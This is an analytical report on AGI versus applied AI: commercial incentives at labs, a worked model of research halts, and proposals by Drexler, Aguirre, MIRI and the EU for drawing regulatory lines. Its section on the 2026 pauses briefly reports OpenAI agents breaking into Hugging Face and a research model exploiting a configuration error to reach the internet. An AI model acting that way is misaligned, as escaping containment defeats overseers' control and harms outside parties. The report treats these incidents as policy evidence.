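Suppose a manager can assign a team to one of two projects. The first will certainly add $50 million to this year's revenue. The second has a 5% chance of producing a new method worth $5 billion in five years. The second project's expected value is $250 million, or about $100 million today if the company discounts future money by 20% a year. That is twice the value of the first project. But 19 out of 20 managers who choose the second will have nothing to show for five years' work, and a manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's sales will choose the first.

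Competition may already have affected how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI used less computation for the final training of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier. Epoch AI thinks that training a larger GPT-5 well would have taken more time and computation, and that market pressure probably led OpenAI not to wait. This is an outsider's inference. If experiments are included, OpenAI may well have used more computation on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5.

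The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had been putting improvements to ChatGPT ahead of longer-term research and that some senior researchers had left as a result. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, disputed this, saying that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of the company's computing power and investment. Epoch AI's figures fit his statement if "research" includes everything except serving customers, but they don't show how much of it was long-term.

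Pressure on Anthropic for quick gains is more likely to come from its computing bills, which it needs growing sales to pay, than from outside shareholders. The company now has to publish financial results every quarter, which could add to the pressure, but outside shareholders can't force it to respond. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the vote, and a trust with no financial stake elects four of the seven directors.

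#### Chollet's claim about OpenAI

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by several years, probably five to ten. His reasons were that the leading laboratories had largely stopped publishing their best research after OpenAI's success, and that excitement about language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room", because nearly everyone now worked on the same method.

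Good evidence supports the complaint that secrecy has slowed the exchange of ideas. Google published the transformer's design in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT on it within a year. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training data. The exchange has not stopped, because some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, still publish detailed reports.

The second complaint depends on whether other methods lost resources or only got a smaller share of a larger total. Suppose a field spends $100 million a year, with $30 million going to language models and $70 million to other methods. If a boom raises the total to $1 billion and language models' share to 90%, the other methods' share falls from 70% to 10%, but their funding rises to $100 million. Nobody has reliable figures for the real split. Money also grows faster than the number of experienced researchers,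 so even a well-funded alternative could struggle to hire.

Later results count against part of Chollet's case. In 2024 he argued that language models were a detour because they could not cope with genuinely new problems. That December he called the results of OpenAI's o3 on his first ARC-AGI test a breakthrough, and by August 2025 he had shortened his own forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are further evidence against his argument, since commercial models now have much of the ability he said they lacked. Language models could still have been a detour, because AGI might have come sooner if the field had kept exploring several methods, but nobody can observe that alternative.

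#### Is the goal itself the problem?

*Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, the 2025 position paper cited earlier, also argues that too many researchers do the same kind of work, but it attributes this to the pursuit of AGI. It names six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals and argues that talk of AGI worsens all of them.

Two of the traps are especially relevant to products. In a "goal lottery", researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than its merits. The paper's example is OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which turns a scientific aim into a commercial one. Another example is the race for the top score on popular tests, which brings researchers money and reputation even when the test is a poor measure of real use. "Generality debt" means relying on a system's flexibility to put off decisions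 about what it is for. A company that builds a model for everything can avoid specifying what the model should do well, but someone will have to do so later, when it may take more effort.

The paper recommends specific goals, a variety of approaches, and a larger role for other disciplines and for communities outside the field. It argues that even Chollet's tests, which he designed partly to encourage new methods, will probably become another score to chase. Chollet also wants more variety, but his aim is for the field to reach AGI sooner, whereas the paper recommends it because it rejects AGI as a common goal.

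The evidence that pursuing AGI causes these problems is weak. The paper says that its points apply to AI research in general, and researchers on narrow tasks were chasing benchmark scores long before any large company named AGI as its aim. One of the paper's best examples is the long neglect of neural networks while industry invested in expert systems. Most of the field had given up on general intelligence by then, so commercial enthusiasm for narrow products can also draw effort away from a good idea.

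### Companies that turned to narrow products

Dileep George and Scott Phoenix founded Vicarious in 2010 to build human-level AI based on ideas about the brain. Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk invested in it. In 2017 its researchers published a vision system that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs, after training on far fewer examples than a standard neural network needs. The company eventually focused on robots that pick and pack goods in warehouses. In 2022 Alphabet's robotics company, Intrinsic, bought it for a reported $100 million, and George and several researchers moved to DeepMind.

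Peter Voss describes the same change of direction in *The Secret is Out*. Since the early 2000s, his companies have alternated between AGI research and products based on it. Around 2019, his team had a working prototype but moved into call centres. The customers needed reliable results quickly, so the engineers added many hand-written rules about language and business. Voss calls this the "Narrow AI Trap" and says he entered it knowingly.

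Voss says the business has brought in more than $100 million from large companies. It also kept a team together, and most of its 12 members have been on the project for at least eight years. But when he returned to AGI in late 2024, the engineers had to strip out the hand-written rules and the other specialised code, because much of what they had built for customers was useless for AGI.

Voss says the current system has roughly the language and reasoning of a child of three or four, and that 50 more people could take it to adult level within 18 to 24 months. He makes these estimates in an article where he also seeks a business partner, and he has largely relied on his team's own tests. If he does need 50 more people, $100 million of revenue over many years didn't produce enough profit to hire them.

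Products are more likely to speed up AGI research when the system for sale is also the system under development. Anthropic's customers pay for improvements to the same model that its researchers are developing, whereas selling to call centres gave Voss an income but little technology he could reuse. Product sales help the large laboratories reach AGI only if general-purpose models lead there. If they don't, the laboratories are repeating Voss's problem on a larger scale, with products that bring in money but contribute little to AGI research.

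### Companies that tried to avoid products

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They announced that the company would have "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect it from short-term commercial pressure. It raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in 2025, at a reported valuation of $32 billion. Gross left for Meta in the summer of 2025, after Meta reportedly tried to buy the company, and Sutskever became chief executive.

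Sutskever, the founder of the best-known AI company without a product, told Patel in November 2025 that he still saw merit in going straight to superintelligence, because it kept the company out of the daily competition for customers. But he said the plan might change because the work could take a long time and because he now thought it valuable for people to see powerful AI in use, which is one of the main arguments for building products. He compared this with aircraft and operating systems, which became safer because people used them, found the faults and fixed them. He added that even under the original plan the company would release its system gradually.

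Yann LeCun announced the same month that he would leave Meta after 12 years to pursue world models at his own company. He told the Financial Times that Meta's product teams, under pressure to catch up after ChatGPT, had chosen safe, proven ideas over newer ones from its researchers. Meta had cut about 600 jobs from its AI division that October, including some in the research lab he founded. His company, AMI Labs, announced in March 2026 that it had raised about $1 billion. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that it was starting with basic research and, unlike ordinary AI start-ups, would not have a product to sell within a few months.

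Other researchers left large laboratories at around the same time:

- Jerry Tworek, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 to do research that he said was hard to do there. According to press reports, his new company is looking for ways to make models learn continually.
- David Silver, who led AlphaGo, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human text. Investors reportedly put in about $1 billion.
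- Liam Fedus of OpenAI and Ekin Dogus Cubuk of DeepMind founded Periodic Labs in 2025 with $300 million, to automate research on new materials.

Periodic Labs has a fairly specific scientific aim, so not everyone who left wanted more freedom to pursue AGI. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz left OpenAI to help found Thinking Machines Lab, but returned in January 2026. Thinking Machines had released a tool for customizing models within its first year.

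These departures show that some leading researchers found product companies restrictive, but not how common that view is, because researchers who are content to stay rarely announce it. They also weaken the claim that commercial success deprives other methods of resources, since the boom in language models has made investors willing to give $1 billion to people who want to replace those models. The oldest of these companies was founded in 2024, so it is too early to tell whether their founders were right to leave.

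### Would the large laboratories get a new method first?

Some people think the choice of method hardly affects who builds AGI. They argue that if language models stop improving, the large laboratories will look for another method, and their chips, data and engineers will still be useful, so the laboratories will either find the new method first or quickly adopt it if someone else does. Finding a method and adopting one require different things, so these claims need to be assessed separately.

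Finding a method may not take much computing power. Google's team trained the larger of the first transformers on eight GPUs. Sutskever made this point to Patel and argued that his company, Safe Superintelligence, was at less of a disadvantage than it seemed, because its rivals spend much of their computing power on customers and much of their research on product features. Anthropic's figures now count against his argument about rivals' computing power. In six months of 2026, Anthropic spent about twice as much on computing for training, research and internal use as Safe Superintelligence had raised in total by late 2025.

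The second part depends on how much of that research concerns new methods. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending about $12 billion a year on such computing. If 2% went to alternatives to current models, they would receive $240 million a year. A start-up that spread $1 billion over four years would have $250 million a year for its one idea, though that would also have to cover salaries. A large laboratory therefore has an overwhelming advantage only if it chooses to search widely for new methods, and nobody outside these companies knows the real percentage.

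Adoption is easier to predict, because the industry has copied major advances quickly. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024 and kept the model's full reasoning secret, yet DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Epoch AI points out that if most research spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what worked can repeat it for a fraction of the cost. This helps large laboratories and start-ups copy each other. A large company can also hire the inventors or buy their firm, as Alphabet did with Vicarious.

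How much carries over to AGI research depends on the method. LeCun's world models run on GPUs, so a laboratory with a large data centre could train bigger ones as soon as it understood the design. Its text would be less useful than video, which Google and Meta have in enormous quantities. Voss's system uses no backpropagation and is meant to run on a single ordinary computer. If it worked, a million GPUs would be little help in building the first one, although they might later help a company run many copies, if the system can use GPUs at all.

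Contracts for existing chips could discourage a change of method. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its managers would have strong reasons to prefer a method that suits those chips. A newcomer would have no such contracts, and it could rent chips if it needed them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using only 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, although other customers were using much of the rest.

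## Can AGI development be slowed without slowing applied AI?

The laboratories most likely to build AGI, or to copy a new route to it, also sell much of the AI that businesses use. A government that wanted to delay AGI would therefore have to stop some of what these companies do and leave the rest alone. Whether it could do so depends on separability, the degree to which people can stop, slow or forecast AGI progress independently of applied AI progress. Arguments about separability often run together three claims:

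- The forecasting claim: progress in applied AI is evidence about when AGI will arrive.
- The stopping claim: if AGI projects stopped, AGI would not arrive.
- The sparing claim: if AGI projects stopped, applied AI could carry on.

The forecasting claim requires only that progress in narrow AI and progress towards AGI move together, which can happen even if the two share no components. Suppose dictation software and AGI research both improve whenever chips get cheaper. Someone could then predict progress towards AGI by tracking the error rate of dictation software, even though closing every dictation company would not delay AGI.

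The stopping claim is true only if applied work leaves undone something that AGI needs. It would still hold if applied developers did 95% of the necessary work, as long as only AGI projects would ever do the other 5%.

Whether slowing AGI development would spare applied AI depends on how much applied AI relies on AGI work. A hospital that trains a scan reader on its own images doesn't need anyone to be pursuing AGI. If AGI development slowed, a legal software company that rents a general-purpose model could keep using today's version, but it wouldn't get the better one it expected next year. General models are now often the best products for narrow tasks, so many more companies rely on them than a few years ago.

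Anyone who proposes to halt AGI and keep applied AI needs both the stopping claim and the sparing claim to be true.

### A simple model of a halt

Suppose that AGI is 100 units of work away. Applied developers do six useful units a year and AGI projects do four, so AGI is ten years off. If the AGI projects stop for good and applied work continues as before, the remaining time becomes

100 / 6 ≈ 16.7 years.

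More generally, the new waiting time is the old one divided by the share of progress that comes from applied work. At a share of 90%, a ten-year wait becomes about 11 years, and at 20% it becomes 50. In this version of the model the stopping claim is false, because the halt only delays AGI.

Now suppose that 20 of the 100 units belong to one necessary component that only AGI projects would develop. Applied developers finish the other 80 units after about 13 years, and then progress stops because the last component is missing. In this case, the stopping claim is true, even though applied developers can do four fifths of the work.

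The effect of a temporary halt is less obvious. The table is based on the assumptions that applied work continues throughout and that the AGI projects return at their old size when the halt ends.

| Length of halt | Units left when it ends | Further years to AGI | Delay compared with no halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | None |
| 5 years | 70 | 7 | 2 years |
| 10 years | 40 | 5 | 5 years |
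| 20 years | 20 | 5 | 15 years |

Each of the first eight years of the halt delays AGI by less than five months, because the shared components keep accumulating. After that, the missing component is the bottleneck, and each extra year of halt delays AGI by a full year.

Because of the accumulated components, AGI is also only five years away when the halt ends, instead of ten, so people have less time to react to each advance. If the AGI projects returned at twice their old size after a 20-year halt, they would need only two and a half years. A halt could still be worthwhile if researchers used it to solve alignment.

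The model depends on assumptions that may be wrong. It assumes that the AGI researchers leave the field. If half of them joined applied companies and were just as productive on the shared components, progress on everything but the missing component would fall from ten units a year to eight, and AGI would take 12.5 years instead of 16.7. The model also assumes that applied developers don't need the AGI projects. If losing new general-purpose models halved their useful output to three units a year, AGI would take 33 years, but applied AI would have slowed too, contradicting the claim that it can be spared.

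The model also assumes steady progress and a known distance to AGI, though nobody knows that distance. People who think the hard part of AGI is making the components work together would assign more of the 100 units to work that only AGI projects do.

Finally, the model assumes that an inspector can tell an AGI project from an applied AI project. A laboratory that had to close its AGI project could rename it product development and keep the same engineers working on the same system.

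### Drawing the line at what a system is like

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that people could get the benefits of general intelligence from "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of AI services that each have a defined job. He sees danger in open-ended agents that transform themselves, but he does not object to AI having broad knowledge or superhuman ability.

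His example is a translation system that might draw on superhuman knowledge of chemistry, law and history but would still take in one text, return another and stop. He would even accept very rapid improvement in basic AI methods, because it would happen in a development process that people can inspect, not inside the products. The line he draws would therefore allow almost all narrow work, including stable agents that carry out limited tasks.

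The overlap of components is a problem for Drexler's plan. He argues that technologies that could enable AGI would also enable comprehensive services, and he accepts that such services could make dangerous agents easier to develop. A world that followed his plan might contain every part of such an agent, so that someone would only need to assemble them.

He replies that agents would offer little that the services didn't already provide, and that powerful AI security services would already exist and could constrain them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo disagrees about the order, and thinks an open-ended agent is the most likely form for the first strongly superhuman AI.

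The full collection of services would meet this report's definition of AGI. Drexler is therefore distinguishing two forms of AGI rather than separating AGI from applied AI, and his plan doesn't depend on the stopping claim.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group, would permit less. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre would allow systems with any two of these, under closer oversight than systems with one. A driverless car is autonomous but narrow, so it would face only the kind of regulation it faces now. He would also allow a general "oracle" that answers questions but cannot act.

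Developers who combined all three properties in one system would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. As a backstop, Aguirre would also cap computation at 10²⁷ total operations behind any model's output and 10²⁰ operations a second while the model runs.

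Many narrow systems are far below those limits. By his figures, AlphaFold used about 1/100,000 as much computation as GPT-4. But he would put an expert virology system in a stricter category even if it were narrow and passive, because a system can be dangerous without being general.

Aguirre acknowledges that the main difficulty with his line is that a large gain in one property tends to bring gains in the others. Engineers can turn an oracle into an agent by asking it what to do next, carrying out its answer, reporting the result and asking again. Some narrow products may also need more generality than they appear to. Driving is nominally one task, but Aguirre notes that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to do it reliably enough.

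He proposes building the limits into the system. Developers could deliberately train a model to be poor at planning, or prove mathematically that people will always be able to switch it off. Such proofs now work only for short programs and simple properties, so the second option depends on research that has not yet succeeded. He also accepts that forgoing AGI would delay some medical advances.

### Drawing the line at computation and research

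In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The ban would last until there was strong public support for developing superintelligence and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

This line exempts all narrow AI, and perhaps an AGI that only matched people. The usual objection is that a laboratory couldn't use it to decide which project to cancel, since nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. Supporters can reply that a short public statement is meant to set the aim, and that governments can work out the rules later.

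Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted such rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller ones would not. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

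Companies could keep running existing models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions, even above the upper limit, for uses such as driverless cars and medical technology. Developers of applied AI would therefore still have today's general-purpose models but would not get much better ones.

A limit on computation weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for five years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes

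3⁵ × 10²⁴ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶

operations today. They would therefore restrict research as well. Their draft covers better ways of training general-purpose models, ways of training outside monitored facilities, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as diagnosis, drug discovery or robots for particular tasks, could continue if it didn't advance general abilities.

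The transformer shows how hard that condition would be to apply. An official reading its inventors' plans in early 2017 would probably have classed the project as applied research on translation, but the transformer became the basis of today's most general models. A rule strict enough to stop such work would also block a good deal of ordinary research on translation and vision. A looser rule would let some general progress through.

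Scher and colleagues partly concede this. They call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" and say the limits might have to be fairly broad within AI. But they argue that if governments limited only chips, better algorithms would offset the limits. Their draft would also reduce the damage from a misjudgement, because any training run above 10²² operations could use only approved methods. A translation team could invent something like the transformer, but it could not legally train a large model with it until the technical body approved it.

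The ban on better chips would affect applied AI more directly. Companies that forecast the weather or recommend videos benefit from cheaper computation whether or not anyone is building AGI.

### The line in European law

The European Union already separates general-purpose models from other AI. Its AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its developer puts it on the market. The developer must, among other things, document the model and publish a summary of its training data.

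In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said that a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. But the Commission treats meeting these criteria only as a sign of generality. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations to transcribe speech meets them, but it isn't general-purpose because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission also gives examples of large, narrow models for playing games and modelling the weather.

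The table compares the EU's thresholds with those in the two proposals.

| Training computation, in operations | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues: needs approval |
| 10²³ | EU: sign of a general-purpose model |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues: banned above this |
| 10²⁵ | EU: presumption of "systemic risk", with extra duties; Aguirre: must be reported |
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre: banned above this |

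A speech transcription model slightly larger than the one in the Commission's example would not be subject to the EU's duties for general-purpose models, but the draft treaty would ban it unless the technical body made an exception.

European law also doesn't impose a developer's duties on most companies that adapt someone else's model. As a rough rule, a company takes on those duties only if its changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A hospital that gives a large general model some extra training on its own records would use far less than that.

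The Act shows that officials can distinguish large narrow models from general ones, at least on paper, by looking at what a finished model does. But a ban on AGI would have to apply before training ends. The Act also regulates general models without trying to stop them, and Aguirre complains that it doesn't recognise AGI as an unacceptable risk.

### What the pauses of 2026 tested

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, but did not halt all research. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it ran smaller-scale training and tests. It restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week later. The PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that the rest of the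 industry was far from a common pause.

A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had used teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

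Customers could still use OpenAI's products during the pause, and the company's annualised revenue held steady over the next two months. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Anthropic's delay matches the proposals more closely because it affects the stage in which a new model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News's *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company postponed this initial training of its next flagship model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would get longer if safety work had not progressed enough by then. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other staff were following them. The delay was still in force in early December, after both of OpenAI's pauses had ended.

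These episodes support the claim that AGI development can be slowed without slowing applied AI, but only over a few weeks. Companies stopped some of their most advanced training and kept selling their existing models. Those models came from earlier training, so customers would feel the effect of a long halt only later. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the Chinese version of the same article, cites an estimate that extending Anthropic's delay beyond January might affect the business in the second half of 2027.

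The pauses barely test the claim about stopping, because they were short and rival laboratories kept working. Anthropic also continued its own smaller experiments, which Amodei expects to make up for part of the lost time. This is a small example of the effect in the model above, where useful work done during a halt leaves less to do afterwards.

### Calls for a slower pace

Some of the strongest demands for a slowdown have come from people who work on the most advanced models. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments to have the option of slowing down but did not ask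 for an immediate halt. Their concern was AI that does AI research, so a slowdown would affect applied products only where they depend on that research.

Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 29 September, companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

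Amodei published a second part on 30 November, with more detailed proposals for Congress. He wants independent audits, outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block dangerous training or releases. He would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. UA.News reports that during the first 14 days after training, the company could use the model for safety work but not for research meant to increase AI's abilities.

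A rule could restrict how people use a model, so the same model could be sold to law firms but barred from AI research. This would suit applied AI well but would be hard to enforce. Any customer can use a coding agent on general sale to do AI research, so a regulator might have to monitor customers as well as laboratories.

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They would raise it in stages as companies proved their safeguards. To track progress, they suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model that typically gives the correct next word a one in eight chance has a perplexity of 8.

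A limit based on perplexity would not affect protein and weather models, because they don't predict ordinary text. But it could miss abilities that a model gains from later training in reasoning. Pachocki admitted, according to UA.News, that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Altman and Brockman did not say what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

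A private agreement to slow down might not be an alternative to legislation, because competition law could treat it as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports no new laws and no real enforcement in the 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay. President Trump has been sceptical of calls to slow down. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact to keep AI under human control, with the support of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

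David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, has dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", or rules that protect established companies from competitors. He argues that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance, but the plan doesn't work for the many small custom models businesses now use. If he is right, a law meant to restrain AGI would burden applied AI most. AI safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

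Amodei says the rules should cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he would let a regulator define where the frontier begins. A threshold of 10²⁵ training operations would exempt a hospital's message sorter and nearly every other narrow system now in use. A threshold based on ability could also cover a small model trained on the outputs of a much larger one.
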